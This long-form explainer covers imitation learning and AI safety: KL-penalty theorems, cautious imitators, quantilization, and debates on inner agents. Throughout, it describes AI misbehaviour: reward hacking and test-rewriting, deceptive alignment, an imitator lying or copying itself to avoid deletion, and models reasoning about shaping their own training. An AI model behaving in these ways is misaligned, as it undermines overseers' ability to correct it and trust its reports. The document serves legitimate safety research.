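Δ is the sum of the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the event and the goal, a constant for the code that searches for a good plan, and a harder-to-interpret term for the target level of reward. The system can get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward.

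If Δ were 30, becoming a profit-maximiser would incur a one-time penalty of 20.8β, or 1.04 at β = 0.05. False advertising earns 0.36 more per answer than the lease, so the gain would exceed the penalty after three answers.

More data about Ruth would hardly help, because the limit doesn't depend on how much of her behaviour the imitator has seen. As the record grows, the simplest events occur, and those still unprecedented take longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, "the millionth order" is a short description, and however long the record, some round number lies beyond it. The system can imitate Ruth faithfully until such an event and then use its whole allowance.

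The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward exists close to the imitator. The claim that such a policy would be harmful is a separate premise, which Cohen and colleagues base on earlier arguments that an agent can secure maximal reward permanently only by taking control of whatever determines it. A training algorithm might also fail to find the policy, and no real language model is an ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues answer the last objection by saying that a failure in perfectly careful and open-minded reasoning should worry anyone making learners more careful and open-minded. If they are right, a better-calibrated imitator could be a worse base policy, because it rules out fewer possibilities.

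Other measures of distance, such as total variation, do worse than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability, even if the base policy copies the human perfectly. With a limit of 0.1, the system could recommend false advertising a tenth of the time, even though Ruth never does. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out answers that have zero probability under the base policy.

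### The teacher who said nothing

To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral to generate a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained an agent to write the teacher's lines, with Mixtral as both its base policy and the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive another model rated the reply.

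An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. The agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or, if the penalty was too strong, never learned anything. The researchers therefore built the agent so that its total KL divergence from the human-imitator over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20.

The agents with a budget of 20 learned to say nothing, and the student also stayed silent. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges are so short that many of them fit into one conversation. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 was too small for complete silence, but the agents with that budget used nearly all of it moving towards silence. The first few replies accounted for most of the budget used. After several empty lines, Mixtral predicts another, so staying silent uses almost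 no more of the budget.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Which teacher is better (%) | Which is more complex or unpredictable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against budget 10 | 84.7 to 15.3 | 71.0 to 29.0 |
| Base model against budget 20 | 88.7 to 11.3 | 96.0 to 4.0 |
| Budget 10 against budget 20 | 82.3 to 17.7 | 85.7 to 14.3 |

With a budget of 10, an agent can always do something that the base policy does in only one of about 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the human writers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts.

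They also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget. Although this halved the divergence per token, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 and more frequent with a budget of 20. The total divergence over a conversation is therefore a better guide to odd behaviour than the average per token, which was only 0.04 in the original experiment with a budget of 10.

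The experiment does not test one step of the argument. In the theory, the system's behaviour is simple *because* it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple anyway and happened to earn high reward. A condescending teacher is also far from catastrophic. But the agent did find a simple, inhuman pattern to which the imitator assigned a small probability, and learned to produce it regularly.

### Asking the human when plausible models disagree

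The imitator in the theorem averages over its hypotheses about the human, so one strange hypothesis is enough to give a strange action some probability. An imitator could instead act only when the plausible hypotheses agree, and otherwise ask the human.

Taylor and colleagues describe a framework of this kind, *KWIK learning* (for "knows what it knows"), which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and gives an answer only if they all agree. Otherwise it outputs a symbol meaning "I don't know", and a human supplies the answer. Taylor and colleagues apply this to a parable about a network that learned to tell American tanks from Soviet ones by the brightness of the photographs. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would ask for help as soon as it saw an American tank on a sunny day.

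If the learner starts with n hypotheses that each predict a definite answer, it asks the human at most n − 1 times, because every disagreement eliminates at least one hypothesis. It makes no mistakes along the way, and new questions needn't resemble old ones. This assumes that one of the hypotheses is correct. In 2016, efficient methods existed only for simple cases, such as small finite sets of hypotheses or linear rules with few variables. A variant that tolerates some errors in all the hypotheses may need exponentially many answers from the human, even for linear rules.

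People's answers vary, so an imitator needs hypotheses about probabilities. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda adapted the idea to this case in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator ranks its models of the human by probability and keeps each one that has at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. For each action, it takes the *lowest* probability that any of these models assigns. The results usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the human with the probability left over. For the furniture question:

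| | Lease | Sofas | Fireproof | Ask Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of an honest Ruth (99% likely) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | |
| Model of a Ruth who sometimes lies (1% likely) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | |
| Ordinary imitator (weighted average) | 0.599 | 0.400 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Cautious imitator, α of 0.01 or less (minimum) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The cautious imitator never recommends false advertising itself, but one time in ten it asks Ruth, who might recommend it. With α = 0.05, it would have discarded the second model and never asked her.

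The guarantees assume that the human's true policy is among the models, with some prior probability w. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never discards the true policy, so α should be far below w. Requests for help become rarer, in the sense that the sum of their cubed probabilities over all time has an expected value of at most |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions. The limit on the probability of a catastrophe also requires that the world respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This limit shrinks only slowly as the catastrophe becomes less likely under the human's policy.

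Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop following the right pattern. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client ever left. Clients want a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent of recommendations. The formal limit is of no use here because, with α at 10⁻¹⁴ and about half a million equally likely models, it is roughly 10⁵⁰, while the sum it limits can't exceed 32,768, the number of steps.

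Cohen and colleagues propose using this cautious imitator as the base policy for reward training. As long as the true model of the human is among those it keeps, it never gives an action more probability than the human would. Any system therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the human, so a budget that limits the first divergence also limits the second. They describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", because the cautious imitator excludes any action the human might never take, not just those the human would certainly never take.

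Nobody knows how to build such an imitator for language. Comparing several separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where catastrophes could happen, because all the models could miss the same possibility. The system would also need a human on call, and might be unable to use its best ideas. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance at most. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also admit that it is unrealistic to assume one of the models matches the human exactly, though they find it plausible that a close approximation would be enough.

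### Sampling from the better part of the human's answers

*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits how much more likely the system is than the human to take any given action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the human's possible actions by expected reward, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction f of the human's total probability, and samples from these in proportion to how often the human takes each one. At f = 1 it is a plain imitator, and as f approaches zero it picks the most rewarding action that the human ever takes.

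A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/f times as frequent as it is under the base policy. In the furniture example, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 recommends the lease 99 per cent of the time and false advertising 1 per cent of the time. It recommends false advertising ten times as often as the base policy does, while the reward-trained system at β = 0.05 recommends it 657 times as often.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee. Suppose the reward leaves out some costs, and the human's own actions incur at most k of them on average. Then the quantilizer's true performance is at least

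(its expected reward) − k/f.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee against the worst possible hidden costs. But plain imitation can still be better than quantilizing. With f = 0.1, quantilizing raises the chance of profit from 0.242 to 0.274 and the chance of false advertising by 0.009. The plain imitator is therefore better if false advertising does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as saving the company does good.

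The guarantee requires that whatever the reward leaves out can only make things worse. If the human's actions also have large benefits that the reward omits, a quantilizer may lose them, and Carey shows that only pure imitation then has any guarantee. If an action's hidden costs are bounded, either imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. *When to use quantilization* also warns that agents choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the human tend to settle on a single action, which may carry all the hidden cost. The KL-penalised policy avoids this as long as β is large enough to keep its answers varied.

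The real Ruth never advertises falsely, so k would be zero for her, but an imitator of Ruth can make mistakes, and a quantilizer that samples from it can make those mistakes up to 1/f times as likely. The factor 1/f also applies to each decision, so over ten decisions with f = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but under the assumption that the costs are independent. Taylor and colleagues thought the main problem was choosing the distribution to sample from, because a random action from it has to be safe, while an action from the best 1 per cent has to solve the task.

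Carey tried the method on three computer games with faulty rewards. In one, a simulated figure that was supposed to hop forwards was rewarded for leaning forwards. In all three games, quantilizers trained on human play achieved a better true score than agents that maximised the faulty reward. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with f = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three to meet the conditions of the guarantee.

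### Whether developers still use the penalty

Leading language models are no longer all trained with a KL penalty, as Cohen and colleagues wrote that they were in 2024. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, removed the penalty "as a common practice" because it restricts how much the model can change, and reports that removing it led to neither instability nor over-optimisation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, dropped it because the two processors used for training didn't have enough memory for a second copy of the model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites work for and against the penalty, including some that found better reasoning and more stable training when it was carefully designed.

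None of these developers gives safety as a reason for keeping or dropping the penalty. Dropping it is less risky in mathematics, where a program can check the answers and the reward contains fewer errors to exploit. When the reward comes from a fallible judge, the penalty hasn't helped much. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that it often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a given divergence. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge that doesn't reason, with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a much stronger judge, was similar at every setting. Such a penalty also didn't stop Damani and colleagues' models from rewriting their own tests, but a distinguisher largely did.

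Reward training seems to keep a model fairly close to its base policy even without a penalty. The model learns from its own answers, so it tends to strengthen solutions it already gives some probability. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model's KL divergence from its base model on a new task reliably predicts how much of its earlier ability it loses. Reinforcement learning lost less than supervised fine-tuning because it found solutions with a lower divergence. Supervised fine-tuning lost even less than reinforcement learning when it was given the correct answers closest to what the base model would have said. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning. Both papers measured lost abilities rather than inhuman behaviour, and the silent teacher also had a low divergence.

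On some tasks, a weaker penalty worsens even the ability that training is meant to improve. *Where to Look* (2026) tested models that had to find a given viewpoint by moving through a scene. After imitation, the model succeeded 24.8 per cent of the time. Reward training lowered this to 15.0 per cent with a penalty weight (β) of 0.05 and 9.4 per cent with a β of 0.01.

A weak penalty can also make a model's answers less varied. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula for π* implies that a very small β should remove the wrong answers and leave the correct ones in the same proportions as before. The system would then answer as the human does when the human is right. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network usually can't represent this distribution exactly. As β shrinks, training pushes the network towards policies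 that nearly always earn the reward, and the easiest of these to reach repeats a handful of correct answers.

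## Whether an imitator could contain an agent with its own goals

Reward training can make an imitator dangerous by giving it a goal. An imitator trained only on human answers could still be dangerous if training happened to create an inner agent with its own goal.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitation learning is very unlikely to end in human extinction. The paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, but a preprint was public by April 2024, so the argument predates most of the evidence on how models reason about their own training.

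Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator probably won't take control of humanity and then let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone and easy to tell from a person, while an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. This applies the copycat argument to the worst possible case, and they think it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a catastrophe.

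Cohen and Hutter's observation about control is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever had the chance to take control. Their observation about extinction doesn't have this problem, since we have plenty of evidence that people don't want everyone dead, and even a tyrant needs subjects. The argument is therefore much better at ruling out extinction, which is all they claim, than at ruling out tyranny.

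It also assumes that the imitation stays accurate when it matters most. Cohen and Hutter collected six arguments that it might not, and rewrote them as numbered steps to identify which step fails.

### A planner simpler than a person

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that because people plan, a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should learn some kind of planning when it imitates their decisions, but probably not exactly the right kind. Suppose it imitates Ruth, who looks only a few years ahead and is satisfied with a decent profit. The learner might infer a planner that looks ahead forever, or one that always wants more profit. Such a planner would probably have reasons Ruth lacks for gathering resources and influence. Krueger was very unsure how serious this problem was. He noted that small errors may be harmless, and that developers could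 restrict the learner to models that don't plan.

In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, a learner that sees competent people at work might settle on "do this as well as possible" because it is a simpler idea than "do this as a human would". For most tasks, the best possible plan includes first taking control of humanity to make success more certain.

Cohen and Hutter reply that no record of human behaviour looks optimal. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is working hard, but nobody would confuse this with taking over the world to guarantee a good paper. They think the argument relies on two ideas of competence, counting ordinary careful work as optimal when describing the data but expecting world domination from the imitator. Supposing that people act optimally in a few special situations would not help, because a model of someone who usually acts like a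 human but sometimes plans perfectly is more complicated than a model of someone who always acts like a human.

Evidence also quickly overcomes a preference for simplicity. Suppose the program for an unlimited planner is 30 bits shorter than the program for a human-like one, so the learner starts out favouring the unlimited planner by 2³⁰ (about a billion) to one. If the unlimited planner's program gives each of Ruth's real answers half the probability that the human-like program does, 30 answers cancel the advantage. After 50, the learner favours the human-like program by about a million to one.

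This works only if the two programs disagree about something in the record, as they often will. Suppose Ruth counts only the next three years' profits. She prefers a plan that earns 10 a year for three years and nothing afterwards to one that earns 6 a year forever, because the first earns 30 in that time and the second earns 18. A planner with no time limit prefers the steady 6, so her answer counts heavily against it. But, as with the first order from Greenland, some of her limits may show only in situations she has never faced, such as how far she would go to ruin a competitor if nobody could find out. The preference for simplicity then decides between the programs. Cohen and Hutter's reply therefore rules out a planner that is always looking for world domination, but not one that differs from Ruth only when an unusual opportunity comes up.

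In a later exchange with Cohen, Krueger added that neural networks often seem to learn a general idea first and its exceptions later. A network might learn to plan before it learns how lazily and cautiously people plan, and be dangerous in between. But if it is learning from old records, the training algorithm scores its guesses during that period and nothing else is done with them. The planner could do harm only if it persisted through the later corrections, and showing that it would requires a further argument.

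### Whether good prediction needs a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has made two arguments that good imitation involves pursuing goals. The older one, from 2008, concerns *oracles*, systems that only answer questions. To predict a person very well, an oracle has to decide what to think about, such as whether to use its limited computation on Ruth's attitude to landlords or on how sentimental she is about sofas. These decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with all the world's resources, so whatever directs the system's attention would seize those resources if it could.

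Cohen and Hutter accept for the sake of argument that such an attention-director exists, although they note that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. They then ask what it would believe about the effects of its choices. It could have either of two models:

- In the *computation model*, its choices affect only the calculation that leads to the prediction. Nothing after the prediction counts.
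- In the *Earth model*, its choices change the state of a particular computer on Earth, and the effects spread from there.

Both models fit everything the attention-director has observed, because engineers build computers so that a calculation affects nothing outside until it produces its output. The computation model is much simpler, so by Occam's razor the attention-director should adopt it. It then has no reason to look for a way to influence the world, such as a hardware fault, because as far as it knows, its choices have no effects there.

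The system may need a detailed understanding of Earth, which contains the computer, to imitate the people who live there. Cohen and Hutter argue that this isn't enough for planning, because a description of Earth covers only what really happens, while a planner has to compare all the choices it might make, including those it won't. The attention-director would also need a rule for how each possible choice would alter that one computer, and knowledge of physics doesn't provide that rule.

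This argument is convincing for a system that predicts old records in one pass, but less so for one that writes, runs programs, reads the results and then trains on the whole sequence. The latter has trained on thousands of cases in which its output changed what it read next, so a model of the world in which nothing happens after the output no longer fits its training data.

Yudkowsky made the newer argument in a 2023 Twitter post. If a system can simulate a human who does mathematics or works out how to reach a goal, then somewhere inside it is "the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". That reasoning might lead to the conclusion that controlling people is the best way to reach almost any goal.

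Cohen and Hutter point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of possible actions and an account of what those actions do. It returns a plan, which is only a string of numbers in memory. If the routine plans how to manufacture computers by sending emails and spending money from a bank account, no computers get made unless something sends the emails. In an imitator of Ruth, the routine works on her goals with her options, because that helps to predict her. The routine would be dangerous if its available actions were to write values directly into the computer's memory, since computing the plan would then carry it out, but predicting Ruth never requires planning with such actions.

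If the imitator runs Ruth's email account, its plans take effect, but they are the plans Ruth would have made. Yudkowsky is still right that the imitator is able to plan, and Cohen and Hutter don't deny it. Developers who later train the system for results can direct that ability toward a different goal. This is why Cohen and colleagues could worry about reward training that starts from an imitator, even though Cohen considers the imitator itself safe.

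Christiano distinguishes between optimisation that results from imitation and optimisation that produces it. In the first case, a copy of Ruth looks for a good chess move because Ruth would, and stops searching where she would stop. In the second, a process with its own goal works out what Ruth would say because saying it serves that goal. Such a system may stop imitating her as soon as something else serves its goal better.

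Christiano expected most real systems to be a mixture and thought that argument alone couldn't settle which kind would dominate. The language models he knew looked strongly like imitation that results in optimisation. Getting them to solve a problem was far easier by having them imitate a person solving it than by constructing a text they could predict only by solving it. He treated every stronger model with this property as weak evidence that a change, if it came, would come later.

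One reply is that an imitator is more likely to become an agent with its own goals as networks grow. A complete description of a human brain is enormous. A system that understood evolution and culture could predict much of human behavior from far less information, but it might have to be an agent to reason that well. On this view, the agent is a shorter program than the full description of a brain, so training will eventually find it.

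Short programs can be very slow, however, and a network has a fixed number of steps to compute each word. A learner that favours fast programs over short ones would be less likely to end up with an agent that works everything out from first principles. It is unclear which kind of program real training favours. The network's size rules out programs that take too long, but among those that fit, common techniques such as keeping the parameters small seem to favour simplicity more than speed.

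### Simulated worlds that send false data

Christiano's own argument for danger, from 2016, starts from the premise that a good predictor considers many possible explanations of its data and gives more weight to simple ones. One possible explanation of Ruth's answers is that the inhabitants of a simulated universe chose to broadcast them.

The inhabitants would do this to gain influence. They suspect that a predictor outside their universe is comparing simple programs, including the one that generates their universe. They can't see the predictor's data, but they can broadcast random samples of what life might look like in worlds where predictors make important decisions, and hope that one of them matches the data. If one does, the predictor gives their program more weight. At a well-chosen moment, they broadcast something that Ruth would never say, such as instructions for building an AI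 that serves them, and the imitator repeats it.

This explanation isn't obviously too complicated to consider, because a universe with simple laws takes few bits to describe, no matter how long its history is or what evolves in it.

Cohen and Hutter's answer is to leave out the middlemen. If the inhabitants draw samples from a collection of important, exploitable worlds, then a program that draws from the same collection directly explains the data equally well, without inhabitants and without any planned mistakes. Let a be the number of bits needed to describe such a collection directly, c the number needed to describe the simulated universe and its broadcasts, and b the number needed to pick out Earth and the place on Earth where the data come from. The direct program has length a + b and the program with deceivers c + b. The deceivers' share relative to the direct program is therefore

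2^(−(c + b)) / 2^(−(a + b)) = 2^(a − c).

If the deceivers take 40 more bits to describe, their program has less than a trillionth of the weight. The b bits needed to locate the data cancel out, because the inhabitants have to find the right location too. Cohen and Hutter think Christiano overlooked this when he suggested that the complexity of locating the data leaves room for a cleverer explanation.

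The argument depends on whether c is larger than a. Cohen and Hutter think it is, because the inhabitants have to be odd as well as intelligent. They have to devote resources to a scheme that will almost certainly fail and whose success they could never confirm. Cohen and Hutter add that if the deceivers were the simpler explanation, we should believe that a demon has been feeding us our own experiences. That conclusion is uncomfortable, but this doesn't prove that a is smaller. "Important and exploitable" is a complicated idea, and the shortest way to specify it might be to run a simple universe until something evolves that can work out what it means.

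This is unlikely to affect any system built soon, because no neural network could simulate a universe well enough to contain the inhabitants. Christiano thought only that the argument might be correct for advanced AI. The argument matters more to people trying to prove that an ideal imitator is safe. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that asks the human when its plausible models disagree. This gives it some protection, because as long as it hasn't discarded the true model, a deceiving model can only make it ask more often.

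### An inner agent that behaves well in training

Krueger's planner and Yudkowsky's attention-director could both be detected if they acted unlike Ruth during training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and four co-authors described an agent that would avoid acting differently until training was over. It knows that it is part of a computer program, that the training algorithm will alter it if it answers unlike the human, and that training will end one day. Whatever its goal, its best strategy is to imitate the human perfectly until then, so that training doesn't change the goal. They call this *deceptive alignment*. Such an agent scores as well as an honest imitator during training, so comparing its answers with Ruth's can't expose it, however many are compared.

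Cohen and Hutter first object that the original paper is about agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its examples involve rewards and goals that extend over time, and it claims only that deception might happen. Hubinger has said the argument covers every kind of machine learning, but Cohen and Hutter think nobody has shown this for imitators.

They then question where the agent would get its beliefs. Training keeps an inner agent only if it helps the network to predict Ruth, and the agent can do that without any idea of what happens after the current prediction. It could treat the network as its entire world and the training examples as messages from somewhere it can't affect. It also doesn't need a belief about which part of the world is "itself". Present planning programs, such as chess programs, seem to manage without one. An agent that regards the network after the next update as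 its own future self has an extra belief that doesn't improve its predictions.

A modern language model, however, learns from text that includes many descriptions of how developers train language models, so it has the facts that the deceptive agent would need. Cohen and Hutter argue more convincingly that the network can encode these facts without any process inside it using them to decide what to output.

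They also argue that training would gradually remove the agent even if it appeared. Some part of the network has to work out how Ruth would answer, and the agent's only useful job during training is to approve that answer every time, which doesn't require an agent. The training algorithm should therefore replace the agent with a constant "yes", or reuse its parameters for something that improves the predictions, such as spotting exceptions. The agent can't prevent this, because it can only approve the answer or interfere with it, and if it interferes, the algorithm corrects it.

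Parts of a network often share parameters, so the agent might be hard to separate from the imitation. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings, it gradually forgets the artists, because training on pictures keeps changing the same parameters. The agent's ability to choose whether to imitate should fade similarly.

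The agent might fade slowly, because training corrects rare deviations only weakly. If the agent approves 99,999 times in 100,000, the algorithm has almost nothing to correct. That leaves other pressures, such as the usual practice of shrinking all parameters slightly at each step, or any use that the rest of the network can make of the agent's parameters. These may be enough in a long training run, but Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the design of the network.

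Deceptive alignment remains possible in a pure imitator, but there is little reason to expect it. Anyone who does expect it would have to explain why training a model to predict the next answer would create an agent with long-term goals. Imitation provides no obvious reason for such goals to form, unlike reward training over long tasks.

### A model that takes itself for a character

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) suggests how an imitator could try to take over the world without containing a hidden agent. A language model continues whatever kind of text it seems to be in. If it treats its own recent outputs as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI, it does what that character would do next, which in such stories is often to take over the world. Branwen presented this scenario as plausible enough to discuss, but not as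 likely.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that a model would make this mistake by itself. Its data come from humans on Earth, and a human author is a better explanation for almost any text than a superintelligence. Someone could cause the mistake deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment that told an AI agent to destroy humanity. But then the model is imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. They can write that the AI "seized the power grid", but writing this wouldn't seize a real power grid, even if the text were sent to the internet.

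That is a good reason not to expect an imitator of novelists to cause extinction, but it is less reassuring about smaller disasters. If a model with access to email continues a story in which the AI threatens an engineer, it may send a real threat to a real engineer, which requires no superhuman ability.

The reply also depends on the model being no more capable than the authors it has read. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that a system trained to predict, rather than only to copy known people, could produce work that no human it has seen could. If the context implies that a much more brilliant person exists, the system may predict what that person would write. It still couldn't exceed what some conceivable human could do, but such a human might be a far better strategist than any novelist. Some of the text that models now learn from was also written by other models rather than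 people.

### Human drives in a faithful copy

The six arguments all describe ways imitation could go wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) raises the concern that successful imitation could also be dangerous. People want to stay alive, and many want power. A faithful imitator would act on the same drives, even without an inner agent or a misunderstanding.

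Suppose an imitator of Ruth learns that its operators plan to delete it. If it responds as Ruth would to a threat against her life, it may lie, plead or try to escape. Ruth would probably think this justified in her own case, so the behaviour would be an accurate imitation, but it would still be a problem for the operators. The imitator could also do things Ruth couldn't, such as copy itself to another computer. Bengio and colleagues point out that the "self" an AI tries to preserve could be a set of goals rather than a particular running program, in which case making copies is a natural way to survive.

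They also reject the idea that imitation keeps a system at a human level. Developers train models on almost all available text, not on one person. An imitator can use tools, write new ones and run them on many machines, and computers can search through possibilities faster than any human, as AlphaGo did in the board game Go. Communication slows down groups of AI systems much less than groups of people, who have to talk or write to each other. An imitator might exceed human ability just by making copies of itself.

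Ruth may be unusually decent, but a model trained on the whole internet has also learned from people who aren't. If one writer in 10,000 would sacrifice anyone to survive, and the model takes on a random writer's character in each conversation, a million conversations will include about a hundred such characters. Developers can reduce that number by choosing more carefully whom the model imitates.

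Cohen and Hutter's argument is only partly reassuring here. An imitator that inherited human drives would presumably be reluctant to see humanity die out, so extinction still seems unlikely. But ambition is also a human drive, and their argument is much weaker against an imitator that merely wants to be in charge. Any limit on its power would have to come mostly from outside, for instance from the many people and other AI systems that would resist it.

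### Models that reason about their own training

Hubinger's deceptive agent has to understand that its answers affect how training changes it. Højmark and Newman (2026) read transcripts of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* reports that the model occasionally considered that training might reinforce whatever it did. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. It did this without being prompted, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models.

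Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could protect those goals in the same way.

OpenAI reports that during reinforcement learning, one of its internal models sometimes considered how its actions might affect the behaviour of future models. Among other things, the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce and asked for some of its outputs to be excluded from training. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, strengthens some behaviours over others.

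This weakens one of Cohen and Hutter's replies to Hubinger. They thought it unnatural for a process inside a network to form beliefs about its own future updates, but these networks write such beliefs down and take them into account. However, all these models had been through reward training, so they are mainly evidence about reward-trained models.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards and graders during reinforcement learning. The developer of GLM-5.3 used a lot of reinforcement learning. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company applied the previous version's training recipe, which includes reinforcement learning, to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces.

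*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the related habit of reasoning about tests and graders instead of the task. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at raising capabilities, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers couldn't easily tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets a higher score, so training strengthens the guessing. An imitator is instead scored on how well it predicts an answer Ruth has already given, and thinking about the next training update usually doesn't help with that.

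There are exceptions, because an imitator copies the reasoning in its data. Web text includes researchers' articles about how training shapes models, and may include transcripts in which other models reason about their own updates. An imitator of that text would produce such reasoning where it fit the context. Developers also train models directly on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called *distillation*. Many people think this explains how Chinese laboratories keep up with American ones, although *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, expresses doubt that it is the main factor. The model GLM-5.3 could in principle have learned to reason about its own updates this way, in which case it would be partly a product of imitation.

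Inferring where its input comes from can also help a model predict what follows. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that text always has some real source, and that any capable language model weighs hypotheses about that source, whether or not in words. A pure predictor given an artificial-looking task should therefore consider that it may come from a test, simply because tests and real requests tend to continue differently. But it has no reason to prefer one outcome of the test to another.

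In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model is trying to please its grader or only knows what the grader likes. They fine-tune the model on invented documents that describe what the grader likes and what someone else, such as the user, likes, then see whose preferences the model follows. Repeating this on copies saved at different points in reinforcement learning shows whether the training makes the model follow the grader's preferences more.

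vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on a smaller scale with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The shift towards the grader didn't appear. Reward training evidently doesn't always produce a reward seeker, though one small replication can't establish how common the effect is. The design would suit the question about imitators well. If researchers ran it on a model that had only ever learned to predict human text, any preference for the grader would have to come from imitation.

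Cam proposes removing details of specific training environments, tests and oversight methods from the pretraining text, since a model can't easily game a test it has never read about. This precaution would apply to pure imitators as well. Cam considers it technically feasible but bases the case mainly on intuition and conceptual arguments, and experiments are still under way. Filtering would remove some of the knowledge that a deceptive agent needs, but not the human drives that worry Bengio and colleagues, because nearly everything people write reflects them.

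## When what a human would say is not true

Even an imitator with no goals of its own can mislead people, because it is trained to say what a human would say, whether or not that is true. If Ruth wrongly believes that cracking her knuckles will give her arthritis, a good imitator of her will repeat the error.

The imitator may also give Ruth's answer when it has better information. Suppose she reads a company's accounts, misses a hidden debt and calls the company sound. An imitator that has learned a lot of bookkeeping may work out that the company is insolvent and that Ruth wouldn't notice. It then imitates her best by calling the company sound.

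The opposite problem arises when the imitator lacks information that Ruth has, such as her landlord's name. It has learned that she answers questions like "Who is your landlord?" with a name, so it makes one up.

Only the invented name is a failure of imitation. More data about Ruth might eventually supply the landlord's real name, but it would also make the imitator better at repeating her mistakes about knuckles and hidden debts.

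### Copied errors

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that has a high probability in the text a model learned from. It contrasts these with ordinary mistakes, such as when the language model GPT-3 answered 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). People don't usually write that, so a better imitator would be less likely to say it. But it may be more likely to say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because people do write that.

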